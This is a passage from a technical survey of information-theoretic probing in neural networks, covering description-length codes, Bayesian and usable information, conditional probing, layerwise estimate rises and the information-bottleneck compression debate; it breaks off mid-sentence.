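Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 25%, 50% and 100% of the data. Each label adds to $L$ the loss of a probe that had not yet seen it, so $L$ is an area under the learning curve. The code is short if a probe can learn the regularity from a few hundred examples and long if it needs most of the data, even if the last probe predicts the labels very well.

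They tested the code in the setting where the dispute began, using ELMo's layers and Hewitt and Liang's real and random part-of-speech tags. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo's layer 0 holds one fixed vector per word, regardless of context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
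|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag can depend on context that layer 0 lacks. But the code was 1.7 times as long for the random tags, because knowing the tags of some words doesn't help predict the tag of a new word. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe settings, while the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed with the random seed, while their code lengths stayed well apart.

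A second method, the variational code, sends the probe's weights explicitly and uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values matter less. Its training also removes unneeded units. At layer 1, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. The results of the two codes usually agreed. One exception was a comparison of trained and randomly initialised ELMo at layer 2, on the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. The variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits, against 56.8 for the trained one), while the online code was clearly shorter for the trained network (55 kilobits, against 65 for the random one).

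Subtracting the expected description length per label from $H(Y)$ still gives a lower bound on the mutual information $I(H;Y)$, because that length can't fall below $H(Y\mid H)$. This bound is looser than the final probe's, since the description length also includes the bits needed to learn the probe.

The extra code length from learning the probe grows with the dataset. If a probe with $k$ free weights retrains after every label, the excess loss of about $k/2n$ nats from limited training data adds up to $k/2$ bits between $n$ and $2n$ examples, so each doubling of the data adds half a bit per weight. Code lengths from datasets of different sizes therefore aren't comparable. The extra length per label, however, shrinks towards zero. With enough data, the code length per label approaches $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid H)$, and the method ranks layers by usable information.

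*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the online code as well suited to fine-tuning neural networks, where the number of weights is a poor guide to a model's complexity. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the code and control tasks to a time-series forecasting model. To save memory, its probe is updated as data arrive, with some older samples mixed in, rather than retrained from scratch for each block.

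*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same area to compare datasets. It defines epiplexity as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of a dataset under a limit on computation, and roughly estimates it as the area under the loss curve above the final loss. For a probe, this area is the part of the online code's length that comes from learning. A large area means that a dataset has a lot of structure for a model to learn, but in probing it counts against the layer, because the probe had to learn to extract information that the layer could have made explicit.

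### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, put the amount of data into the definition. An agent starts with a prior over a probe's weights, observes a dataset $D$ of $n$ labelled examples, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Write $q_D(y)$ and $q_D(y\mid h)$ for its predictions without and with the activations. Bayesian mutual information is the drop in expected loss on new examples:

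$$I_D(H\to Y)=\mathbb{E}\log\frac{1}{q_D(y)}-\mathbb{E}\log\frac{1}{q_D(y\mid h)}.$$

The averages are over the true distribution, so the agent's confidence alone doesn't increase the Bayesian information. Pimentel and Cotterell illustrate this with two independent variables and an agent that expects them to match. With two equally common classes and no data, the agent gives the matching class a probability of 2/3. Its loss is 1.085 bits with the second variable and 1 bit without it, so the Bayesian information is −0.085 bits, although the mutual information is zero. Under standard conditions, as the agent sees more data, the Bayesian information approaches the mutual information if the family contains the true probabilities, and usable information if it doesn't.

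The three quantities differ in which shortfalls they treat as errors:

| Quantity | Shortfall from a limited family | Shortfall from limited training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Error | Error |
| Usable information | Part of the quantity | Error |
| Bayesian mutual information | Part of the quantity | Part of the quantity |

In practice, one plots the value against $n$. Pimentel and Cotterell did this for parts of speech and grammatical relations in Basque, English, Marathi and Turkish, using 50 training sets per task and language that ranged in size from one example to the whole corpus. With few examples of English grammatical relations, the vectors from BERT and two related models gave negative values, while the simpler fastText vectors gave positive ones. With the full English data, ALBERT, one of the two related models, gave the highest value. Which representation is better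 can therefore depend on how much labelled data the user has, and neither mutual information nor usable information can capture this.

Some of the negative values may arise because Pimentel and Cotterell used only the single most probable setting of the probe's weights. Exact Bayesian prediction averages over all plausible weights, which is infeasible for a neural probe. A single setting is more prone to overconfidence with only a handful of examples, so the exact average might have given less negative values.

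### A probe copied from the network

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* bases the family of probes on the network under study. To find out how much information a component could extract from its input, it proposes training a probe with exactly that component's architecture. The 2022 paper applied this to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that receive several words at once. A head assigns each word a set of weights over the other words. The probe treats these weights as the strengths of possible grammatical links, and gives each candidate tree for the sentence a probability proportional to the product of the weights along its links. Normalizing these probabilities requires summing the products over all trees. There are too many trees to list, but the matrix-tree theorem gives the exact sum without listing them.

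An English sentence carries an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its tree, based on a deep network. The best attention-head probe extracted 28.0 of these bits, or 90%, from BERT's seventh layer, and the best results for RoBERTa and ALBERT were 82% and 89%. The probe missed most of the tree in an untrained transformer, even though mutual information should be about the same in trained and untrained networks. An earlier kind of probe, equivalent to a head that must use the same matrix for both words in a pair, recovered at most 23 bits, so the exact form of the probe family matters. The percentages may be too high, because the 31.2-bit estimate would be too low if the deep network was an imperfect probe.

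The result concerns what a head could extract after training for the purpose. Whether BERT's own heads extract it is a separate question.

More recent studies go further and use a component with its trained weights. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, applied a language model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. They measured how well each layer predicts an answer that is stated in the prompt and sometimes contradicts what the model has memorised. In Llama models, some middle layers predicted it better than the last layer did. Multiplying the activations at one well-chosen layer by five raised Llama2-7B's share of correct answers from 54% to 75%. Reading the answer directly from the best layer gave 71%, so most of the gain was available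 without changing the activations.

Because nothing is trained, the family contains only one predictor. A low value may then mean only that the layer stores the answer in different coordinates from the last layer, and a linear probe on that layer could still find it. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) uses the same output step to judge how reliable the model's answer is. It compares each layer's predictive entropy with and without the question and adds up the differences.

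### Information beyond a baseline

Researchers often want to know what a layer adds to a simpler baseline, such as the identity of the word. Pimentel and colleagues measure this gain by subtracting the loss of a probe on the layer from the loss of a probe on the baseline. This works for mutual information but can fail for usable information. Suppose the target consists of two independent bits. A linear probe can read only the first bit from the baseline and only the second from a deep layer, which has scrambled the first. The probe gets one bit from each, so the difference is zero, even though the layer makes a new bit available.

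Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the baseline $B$ to both probes. One receives the baseline together with the activations, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in their place. The difference in loss estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(H\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,H).$$

In the example, this is one bit, because the two sources together give two bits and the baseline alone gives one. This method, called conditional probing, no longer penalises a layer for losing information that the baseline already supplies.

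The main test concerned Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second partly because the word is easier to identify from the first. With linear probes and ELMo's word vectors as the baseline, subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the gap, so the suspicion was partly right. In RoBERTa, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers, but the loss was in information already available from the word vectors. Conditioning did not change the pattern for names or sentiment.

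A conditional gain is hard to interpret without a scale, so Garg compares it with the most that the full input could add to the baseline. In the experiment where a change in the data lowered a probe's $R^2$, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the most that a linear readout of the full input could add also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The representation therefore supplied about 95% of the available gain both before and after the change.

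Garg also computed baselines for several well-known probing results, using only surface features of the text such as short runs of letters or words. Published probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only the conversation's words reached 92% to 98%. The evidence was much stronger for the claim that language models represent whether a statement is true. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations reached 97%, while the surface baseline was at chance. Garg's baselines come from a mixture of linear and nonlinear predictors, so a linear probe may score below a baseline because it is linear. Conditional probing doesn't have this mismatch, since both of its probes come from the same family.

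### Is the choice of family arbitrary?

Pimentel and Cotterell say that restricting a study to linear probes "seems arbitrary", and the restriction can change which of two layers ranks higher. Compare the layer that holds $a$ and $b$ with a layer whose single unit agrees with their XOR 90% of the time. With linear probes, the second layer has more usable information about the XOR, 0.531 bits against 0. With a family that may also use the product $ab$, the first layer has more, 1 bit against 0.531, because $a+b-2ab$ equals the XOR. Both rankings are correct, so a claim that one layer has more usable information than another is incomplete without the probe family.

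Hewitt and colleagues accept this and treat the family as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores a property. They want it chosen on grounds outside the theory, and they decline to say which family is correct. They also reply that description length has the same problem, since Alice and Bob must agree on an architecture too. The evidence that description length is stable is limited, because all ten settings were neural probes with one or two hidden layers, and the code might rank layers differently with a linear probe. The architectural principle gives a better basis for the choice where it applies, because the network's designers have already fixed the family, but it applies only to questions about a particular component.

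Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive the probe family instead. They consider two networks that always produce the same output scores, each computing them linearly from its last hidden layer. They prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the two hidden layers differ only by an affine map (multiplication by an invertible matrix, plus a constant vector). A property that a probe can read in one network should then be readable in the other, so the family should stay the same under any affine change of coordinates. To keep the probe shallow, they also require its possible scoring functions to form a finite-dimensional linear space. The only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of activations, which is enough for the XOR.

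Neural probes of a fixed size also meet the requirement about affine changes, since their first layer can absorb them. The theorem excludes these probes by its second requirement, that probes form a linear space, because adding two of them generally produces a larger one. Someone who finds that requirement unimportant has no reason to give them up. The argument from equal outputs also covers only the last hidden layer.

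The two requirements don't settle which degree to use. A polynomial of degree below $m$ extracts no information about the XOR of $m$ independent fair bits, but a high degree is impractical, since a full polynomial of degree 2 on 4,096 activations already has 8.4 million coefficients. Lee and Kondor therefore tested a smaller version that adds a single product of two linear scores to a linear probe. On a task that required comparing two words, it raised the AUC by 17 to 20 percentage points across several sizes of the language model Pythia. Running both this probe and the linear one when comparing layers takes little extra compute, and it would expose a reversal like the one in the XOR example.

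## Why do estimates rise in later layers if processing cannot add information?

Probe scores are rarely highest at the first layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the final one, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network. By the data processing inequality, however, the true information about a target cannot increase from one layer to the next.

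Apart from sampling noise, the estimate at layer $\ell$ is $\hat I_\ell=I_\ell-G_\ell$, the true information minus the approximation gap. The estimate can therefore rise for two reasons, both of which occur in transformers. The gap can shrink by more than the information does. The true information can also rise if the vectors being compared do not form a Markov chain, because the data processing inequality then does not apply to them.

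Where the layers do form a chain, a rising curve gives better lower bounds than it seems to. Suppose the expected estimates for four successive layers are 1.2, 1.6, 1.9 and 1.7 nats. The third layer carries at least 1.9 nats, so the first two must as well. The best bound for each layer is the highest estimate at that layer or any later one, here 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. (With noisy estimates, picking the highest adds a small upward bias.)

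### A change of format

Choi and colleagues studied the rise in the speech model XLS-R, using the two probes mentioned earlier: a linear classifier and the rest of the network, retrained for the task. They cut single words and phonemes out of recordings in six languages, discarded rare classes and clips longer than two seconds, and averaged each layer's vectors over time. This left 76 words and 99 phonemes. They call the retraining fine-tuning, but the retrained layers are still a probe, because the layer under study and all the layers below it stay frozen. The top layer has no layers above it to retrain, so there the two probes are the same.

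For words, the linear probe's estimate peaked in the middle layers. Fine-tuning gave a higher estimate, which dropped steeply near the top, where few layers remained to retrain. Choi and colleagues also tried a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units at five of the layers, and its estimates lay between the other two. They conclude that the word information is there all along, and that the middle layers put it into a form a linear classifier can read. Usable information can rise in this way, as in the XOR example, and so can the Bayesian version of mutual information. Pimentel and Cotterell prove that the data processing inequality fails for the Bayesian version, and call the inequality "very unintuitive from a practical perspective".

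The fall in the fine-tuned curve is weaker evidence than it looks. A probe on layer 5 can match the best probe on layer 6 by keeping layer 6 at its original weights and using that same probe after it. If training finds the best weights, the fine-tuned estimate therefore can't rise with depth, regardless of how the true information changes. The height of the curve matters more, because wherever an early layer's fine-tuned estimate exceeds the linear probe's peak, that layer already held at least as much information as the linear probe found later.

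The linear curve for phonemes had no peak in the middle. Choi and colleagues suspected that task difficulty was responsible, so they made the word task easier by keeping only words with more recordings. The peak in the word curve flattened, while the fine-tuned estimate stayed at roughly the same share of the label entropy. Difficulty may not explain everything, though, because the paper describes the phoneme curve as never falling with depth and the curve for easy words as never rising. These are opposite shapes, unless one description is a mistake.

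### What the margin adds

A linear probe can improve even after the classes have become perfectly separable. For two classes, it computes a score $z=w\cdot h+b$ and gives class 1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Its margin on an example is $z$ if the label is 1 and $-z$ if the label is 0. Suppose the margin is at least $m>0$ on every example. The activations then determine the label, so $I(H;Y)=H(Y)$ and the probe's whole loss is approximation gap:

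$$G=\mathrm{CE}(q)\ \le\ \log(1+e^{-m})\ <\ e^{-m}\ \text{nats}.$$

A margin of 2 leaves the estimate at most 0.127 nats below $H(Y)$, and a margin of 5 leaves it at most 0.007 nats below. A layer that moves the classes further apart can therefore raise the estimate while the information stays at $H(Y)$.

Choi and colleagues state the bound $e^{-d}$ for a margin $d$ between balanced classes, but their proof contains an error. They put the probe's raw scores $T$ into the Donsker-Varadhan formula, then replace the average of $e^T$ over true pairs with $e$ raised to the average of $T$. This step requires the first quantity to be no larger than the second, but by Jensen's inequality it is at least as large. If the scores on true pairs are close to 0 for half the examples and 10 for the other half, the gap in their formula is 4.3 nats, although the bound is less than 1. The bound still holds for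 the ordinary classifier estimate. A classifier converts the scores into probabilities, so its loss depends only on the difference between the right class's score and the wrong one's. In their construction that difference is always greater than $d$, so the bound follows directly from the logistic loss.

They propose defining how good a representation is by its margin, but doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles every margin without changing the layer. With unlimited weights, a linear probe can bring the gap arbitrarily close to zero on any separable layer, however narrow the space between the classes.

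The margin therefore needs a limit on the weights, say $\|w\|\le R$. Let $\gamma$ be the distance from the best decision boundary to the nearest example. The largest margin the probe can guarantee is then $R\gamma$, and the gap is below $e^{-R\gamma}$. With $R=10$, increasing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the limit on the gap from 0.313 to 0.007 nats. Early stopping and penalties on large weights impose such a limit in practice. But $\gamma$ also grows if a layer just multiplies all its activations by a constant, so one should standardise the activations before comparing margins across layers.

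*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) measured both the separation between two classes and probe performance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the separation grew through the early blocks and levelled off near block 14, where the probe's AUC peaked at 0.914. This is consistent with the blocks changing the format of the information rather than adding to it. However, the exact position of a peak can mean little. On a synthetic benchmark in the same study, the AUC reached 1.000 at several late blocks, so the choice of a best block among them was arbitrary.

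### One position or the whole layer

A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token position, and most probes read only one of them. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, states the inequality for a layer's vectors at all positions together, provided the next layer receives no other input. Information at an individual position may still increase, because attention brings it from elsewhere. In a model that reads from left to right, what holds for the vector $h_t$ at position $t$ is

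$$I\big(h_t^{\ell+1};Y\big)\ \le\ I\big(h_1^{\ell},\dots,h_t^{\ell};Y\big),$$

which sets no order between $h_t^{\ell+1}$ and $h_t^{\ell}$.

Suppose two tokens hold independent fair bits, $a$ at position 1 and $b$ at position 2, and the target is their XOR. We probe position 2. In the first layer, attention copies $a$ to that position. The second layer adds a unit that is 1 only when both bits are 1.

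| After layer | Contents of position 2 | Information at position 2 (bits) | Linear probe at position 2 (bits) | Information in the whole layer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $b$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | $a$, $b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | $a$, $b$, the added unit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Attention raises the true information at position 2, and the next layer changes its format. With only a linear probe, we see a single rise, at layer 2, and can't tell which step caused it, but stronger probes let us tell. After layer 1, a nonlinear probe at position 2 can recover the bit, so its format was what kept the linear probe from recovering it. At layer 0, no probe at position 2 can recover the bit, but a nonlinear probe on both positions can.

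*InfoFlow* (2026) shows such a transfer in a transformer trained to add the first three inputs. The network gives its answer at a classification token, which is the same for every input and so starts with no information about the sum. After training, that token puts a third of its attention on each of the first three positions and none on the others. If the inputs were fair bits, the token's information about the sum would rise from 0 to 1.81 bits in one step.

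Averaging over positions also breaks the chain, because the average at one layer does not determine the average at the next. This makes the XLS-R result harder to interpret. "Tap" and "pat" contain much the same sounds in a different order. If early vectors describe only short stretches of sound, the two words have similar averages in early layers, but attention to neighbouring sounds can make the averages differ later. The retrained layers presumably received all the vectors before averaging, so part of their advantage may come from the order of the sounds. Comparing the linear probe with the probe that has one hidden layer avoids this problem if both read the same averages. The probe with the hidden layer also gave higher estimates, which suggests that the format of the information limited what the linear probe could read.

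Under a strict reading of mutual information, movement between positions matters less than the toy example suggests. Standard attention gives every visible position a positive weight, however small, so a single layer can leave a trace of the whole prompt at the last token. Nikolaou and colleagues found no two prompts with the same last-token vector in any layer they tested. The true information at the last token may therefore reach its maximum very early. Later rises in the estimates would again come from changes of format, as attention enlarges a faint trace until a simple probe can decode it.

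### Curves at single positions in language models

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) estimated information at single positions by counting. They trained the same architecture to predict the next word, to restore hidden or altered words, and to translate. From each network they collected the vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words or word pieces, and sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters. They computed the mutual information between each vector's cluster and the word at its position.

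Information about the current word fell with depth in the next-word model, and fell less in the translation model. In the model that restores words, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues note that the information in an entire layer cannot recover this way, and infer that the extra information came from other positions. When they replaced some words at random, information about the original word, which the network had to restore, rose with depth while information about the replacement fell.

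The rise in information about the original word must involve other positions, because the random replacement carries no information about the word it replaced. For an unaltered word, the recovery in information is less certain evidence that other positions are involved. Clusters reflect the largest differences between vectors, so if a word's identity moves into smaller differences, the clusters lose it even though it is still in the vectors. The recovery could therefore be another change of format.

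Transfer by attention is easiest to recognise at a token that has no information of its own about the target, such as a comma. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) probed the comma between items while a vision-language model listed which panels of an image showed a requested shape. A linear probe on the comma's vector identified the panel just written in 94% of cases at layer 12 and 100% at layer 18. It identified the next panel in 98% of cases at layer 18 and 100% at layer 20. At layer 21, a group of attention heads at the comma directed 52% of their image attention to the next panel and only 4% to the one just written.

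*How Much is Left?* (2026) leaves the cause more open. Its probes predicted how many tokens Qwen3-4B had left to write in its answers to arithmetic word problems. The error was high in the early layers, fell mostly in the middle third of the network and levelled off at around 80 tokens. A probe on the token embeddings did badly, so the current token alone is not enough to predict the count, and context must have reached the position. A linear probe cannot show whether that context arrived in the middle layers or only became readable there. A probe that combined all layers also beat every single-layer probe. In a chain, the first layer already holds all the information that later layers do, so combining layers could not increase the true information.

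The shape of the curve also varies. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same family of text benchmarks as Skean and colleagues, but found that scores rose up to the middle layers, dipped, and recovered near the top. The best layer was usually among the last few. Both studies represent a whole text by one vector per layer, so the peak and the second rise are consistent with the inequality, and neither study separates changes in the information's format from its movement.

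### From the last hidden state to the output

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tracked image information to the end of the network. They showed three vision-language models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object, requesting a one-word answer. The images were a set of photographs and 2,400 computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects, along with noise-distorted versions of each scene. They trained linear probes at the position that produces the first word of the answer. Some probes took a layer's hidden state as input, and others took the logits, the scores the network assigns to possible next tokens. They kept all versions of an image in the same split.

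The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the generated scenes. It gives the numbers of logits as ranges because they are multiples of network depth, which varied between models.

| Probe input | Colour of the object asked about (accuracy) | Size of that object (accuracy) | Number of other objects (mean error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| 495–615 logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
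| 66–82 logits | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| 2 logits | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |

The logits depend only on the last hidden state at the same position, so the inequality holds here for a single position. They are a linear function of that state after normalisation, so any linear probe on the logits is equivalent to some linear probe on the normalised state. This step therefore can't make the information easier for a linear probe to read either. Probes gain from reading more logits because they see more of the same vector. Surprisingly, a probe can predict the object's colour from about 70 numbers as well as from the best hidden layer, even when the question did not mention it.

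Before this last step, the best hidden layer was always an intermediate one, though the last layer was usually about as good. The rise towards the best layer is consistent with information moving between positions, since the probed position belongs to the text and information about the image has to reach it through attention. In Llama-3.2-11B, another of the three models, image features enter the language network through separate attention layers at several depths. This violates Chedid's condition that a layer receive no additional input, so even all the text positions together can gain information about the image.

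### When the target is the network's own state

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, report estimates that rise in later layers for another reason, which is that the target itself comes from the last layer. They trained an eight-layer language model on web text. The target was the model's last-layer state at the end of the prompt, which fixes the probabilities for the next token. They divided the prompt's positions at each layer into blocks of 16. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress data and reconstruct it, turned each block into one of 1,024 codes, and a second one turned the target into one of 64. They then estimated mutual information from how often the codes occurred together, and divided it by the highest value in the experiment. The result was highest in the last layers and the most recent block, and declined towards earlier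 ones.

The target here is at the end of the chain, not its source, so the data processing inequality means that a whole layer closer to the target carries at least as much information about it as one further away. In a frozen network without noise, each whole layer completely determines the target, so the true information about the target's code is the same at every depth. It equals the entropy of that code, which is at most 6 bits.

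The measured curve rises because the blocks leave out positions and the codes leave out detail, so the estimates depend on how information moves between positions and how it is represented. At the last layer, the most recent block contains the target. At lower layers, some of what determines the target lies in other blocks. The autoencoder also keeps whatever helps it reconstruct 16 vectors, whether or not it is relevant to the next token. In tests on constructed data, the codes ranked different amounts of shared information correctly, and larger codebooks came closer to the true values. Those tests varied the strength of the dependence but did not compare layers.

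Two formulas in the paper's appendix need correcting. Counting underestimates the joint entropy of two codes more than their separate entropies, so it overestimates their mutual information, by about

$$\frac{(K_A-1)(K_B-1)}{2N}\ \text{nats}$$

for $K_A$ and $K_B$ possible codes and $N$ samples. The paper prints this bias with a minus sign and adds the same amount as a correction, which would double the error. The harm is slight, because with 1,024 and 64 codes and a million samples the bias is only 0.03 nats, and most of the reported values are uncorrected.

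The other mistake affects a conclusion. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues wanted to measure how much the first 15 positions of the latest block add to the final one, but they subtracted the information in those 15 positions from the information in all 16. By the chain rule, that difference is what the final position adds to the other 15. The resulting values, about 0.3 on the normalised scale, therefore don't support their claim that most of the block's information comes from its final position. To test that claim, they would need to subtract the information in the final position alone from the information in all 16.

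## Can one estimate how much of its input a layer keeps?

The target of a probe can also be the network's input. The quantity to estimate is then $I(X;H)$, the information a layer keeps about the input, and it is at the centre of a long dispute over how deep networks learn. The dispute goes back to the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999. On this view, a good representation keeps the input's information about the label and discards the rest, so it should minimise

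$$I(X;H)-\beta\,I(H;Y),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much label information is worth relative to the cost of input information.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training moves a network towards such representations in two phases. The layers first gain information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lose information about the input in a much longer compression phase. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples, and believed that the compression largely explains why deep networks overfit so little.

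Their network took 12 binary digits as input, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns. The input carried about 0.99 bits of information about a binary label. The hidden layers narrowed towards the output and used the tanh activation function, whose values lie between −1 and 1. They divided this range into 30 equal bins, replaced every activation by its bin, and computed each layer's information about the input and about the label by counting over all 4,096 patterns. They repeated this for 50 random initialisations, each with its own random training set. Label information rose during the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), and input information then fell over thousands more.

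Since they counted over every possible input, a small sample can't explain the result. The difficulty is in the quantity itself.

### A constant or infinite quantity

In a deterministic network, the input determines the activations, so with finitely many inputs $I(X;H)=H(H)-H(H\mid X)=H(H)$. If the layer maps $n$ equally likely inputs to $n$ different activation vectors, each vector has probability $1/n$ and the information is $\log_2 n$, which is 12 bits for 4,096 patterns. A tanh layer maps the patterns to different vectors for all weights except a set of volume zero, even if the layer is narrow, because a single real number can take 4,096 different values. The true information in every hidden layer is therefore 12 bits before, during and after training.

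With continuous inputs, the information is usually infinite. Suppose $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and a unit copies it. The first binary digit of the activation gives one bit about the input, the first ten digits give ten bits, and the digits continue forever, so the total is infinite. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Bernhard Geiger's review of the dispute, cites a theorem that extends this to many common activation functions, including tanh.

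The information a layer has about a discrete label is finite, because $I(H;Y)$ can't exceed $H(Y)$. But in this experiment it is also constant, because a layer that keeps all the patterns distinct retains all 0.99 bits that the input has about the label. The measured rise in label information during the fitting phase must therefore also come from the bins.

Label information is finite, so one can use a network's accuracy to detect a bad estimate of it. Geiger's review describes a study of handwritten digits that estimated about 1 bit of label information in the last layer of a network with 96.93% accuracy. By Fano's inequality, that accuracy on ten equally common classes requires at least 3.0 bits. No such check exists for information about continuous inputs, because the true value is infinite and every finite estimate is therefore too low.

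### What the bins measure

Binning measures $I(X;\mathrm{Bin}(H))=H(\mathrm{Bin}(H))$, the entropy of the distribution of activation vectors across cells. This entropy decreases when activation vectors that were in different cells move into the same one.

Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, showed how training can cause this. For one tanh unit with a standard Gaussian input, a single weight $w$ and the same 30 bins, the measured information is 2.6 bits at $w=0.1$, because the activations stay close to zero and occupy few bins. At $w=1$, the activations fill the range almost evenly, which gives 4.9 bits. At $w=10$, most inputs push the unit close to −1 or 1, and the value drops to 2.0 bits. As $w$ grows further, the value approaches 1 bit because nearly every activation is in one of the two outermost bins. Training usually starts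 with small weights and enlarges them, so the measured information rises and then falls, even though the true information is infinite for every nonzero $w$.

If this explanation is right, compression should disappear with an activation function that doesn't flatten at both ends. Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the original result with tanh, then switched to ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They divided the range between the lowest and highest ReLU activations reached during training into 100 equal bins. The measured information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Softsign, which flattens at both ends but more gently than tanh, showed modest compression, and softplus, a smoothed ReLU, showed none.

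They also kept the tanh network and changed only the bins. When they spaced the bins evenly in each unit's input instead of its output, compression disappeared from most layers. When they used the computer's full numerical precision, roughly $2^{32}$ bins per unit, most layers stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the narrowest layers near the output lost information, very late, when their activations came so close to −1 or 1 that the computer rounded different values to the same number.

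Tanh networks did not need random batches to compress. They compressed about as much when trained by gradient descent on the whole training set. Compression also did not go together with good performance on new data. A tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns compressed while it overfitted, and a network with only linear units generalised well without compressing.

An experiment by Saxe and colleagues supports part of the original intuition. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that were pure noise. Information about the noise inputs rose at first, then fell while the network was still fitting the task, but total information about the input kept rising. A network can therefore discard irrelevant detail without a separate compression phase, and measuring only total information would not show this.

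### Noise inside the network

The activation function doesn't fully explain compression. Geiger's review reports a study in which ReLU networks compressed once the researchers penalised large weights. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld and colleagues looked for the common cause. They first made the mutual information meaningful by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to the output of every hidden unit, both in training and in use. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the bottleneck objective.) The same input now produces different activations each time, so the information is finite and depends on the weights. The data processing inequality also holds, since each layer receives the noisy output of the one before.

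Small amounts of noise hardly changed the network. A digit classifier made 50 errors on validation images without noise, 51 with $\beta=0.1$ and 86 with $\beta=0.2$, but 2,200 with $\beta=0.5$. When $\beta$ was small, the activations before noise was added also remained similar to those of the noiseless network.

They estimated the information using the known noise distribution. The density of a layer's activations is approximately a mixture of Gaussians, one centred on each activation vector computed before the layer's own noise is added. The estimate is the entropy of this mixture minus the average entropy of the activations for a fixed input. The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the layer's width. For the small network from the original dispute, their theorem required 4 billion samples to keep the error within about a tenth of the plotted range. They used 4 million,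 after checking that more did not change the result.

The information falls when a unit's outputs for different inputs become too close to distinguish through the noise. For example, a single noisy tanh unit receives one of four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and must separate 3 from the others. The information is 2 bits while all four outputs remain distinguishable. As the weight grows, tanh squeezes the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 together near −1. The information drops to 1.5 bits when two of these outputs have merged and to 0.81 bits when all three have. It fell in these two steps during training.

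In the full tanh network with $\beta=0.005$, the information in each layer likewise rose as the activation vectors spread out and fell as they gathered into clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal prevented tight clusters and removed the compression. Test accuracy was 98% with the penalty and 97% without it. In the unpenalised network, the test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 while two of the layers were still compressing. A linear network also formed clusters and compressed, so saturated units are not the only cause of compression.

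The binned entropy rose and fell with the information in these noisy networks. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore conclude that the earlier studies of deterministic networks had measured clustering. The original curves thus show a real change during training in the distances between activation vectors. In wide layers, the binned entropy fails even as a measure of clustering. With only two bins per unit in a convolutional digit classifier, it stayed near its maximum for 10,000 images, $\ln 10{,}000=9.21$ nats, although the distances between images showed clear clusters in the later layers.

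### What added noise changes in the question

Without noise, $I(X;H)$ measures whether a layer keeps inputs apart at all. With noise, it measures whether the layer keeps them further apart than the noise can blur. For one linear unit with a standard Gaussian input, weight $w$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the information is

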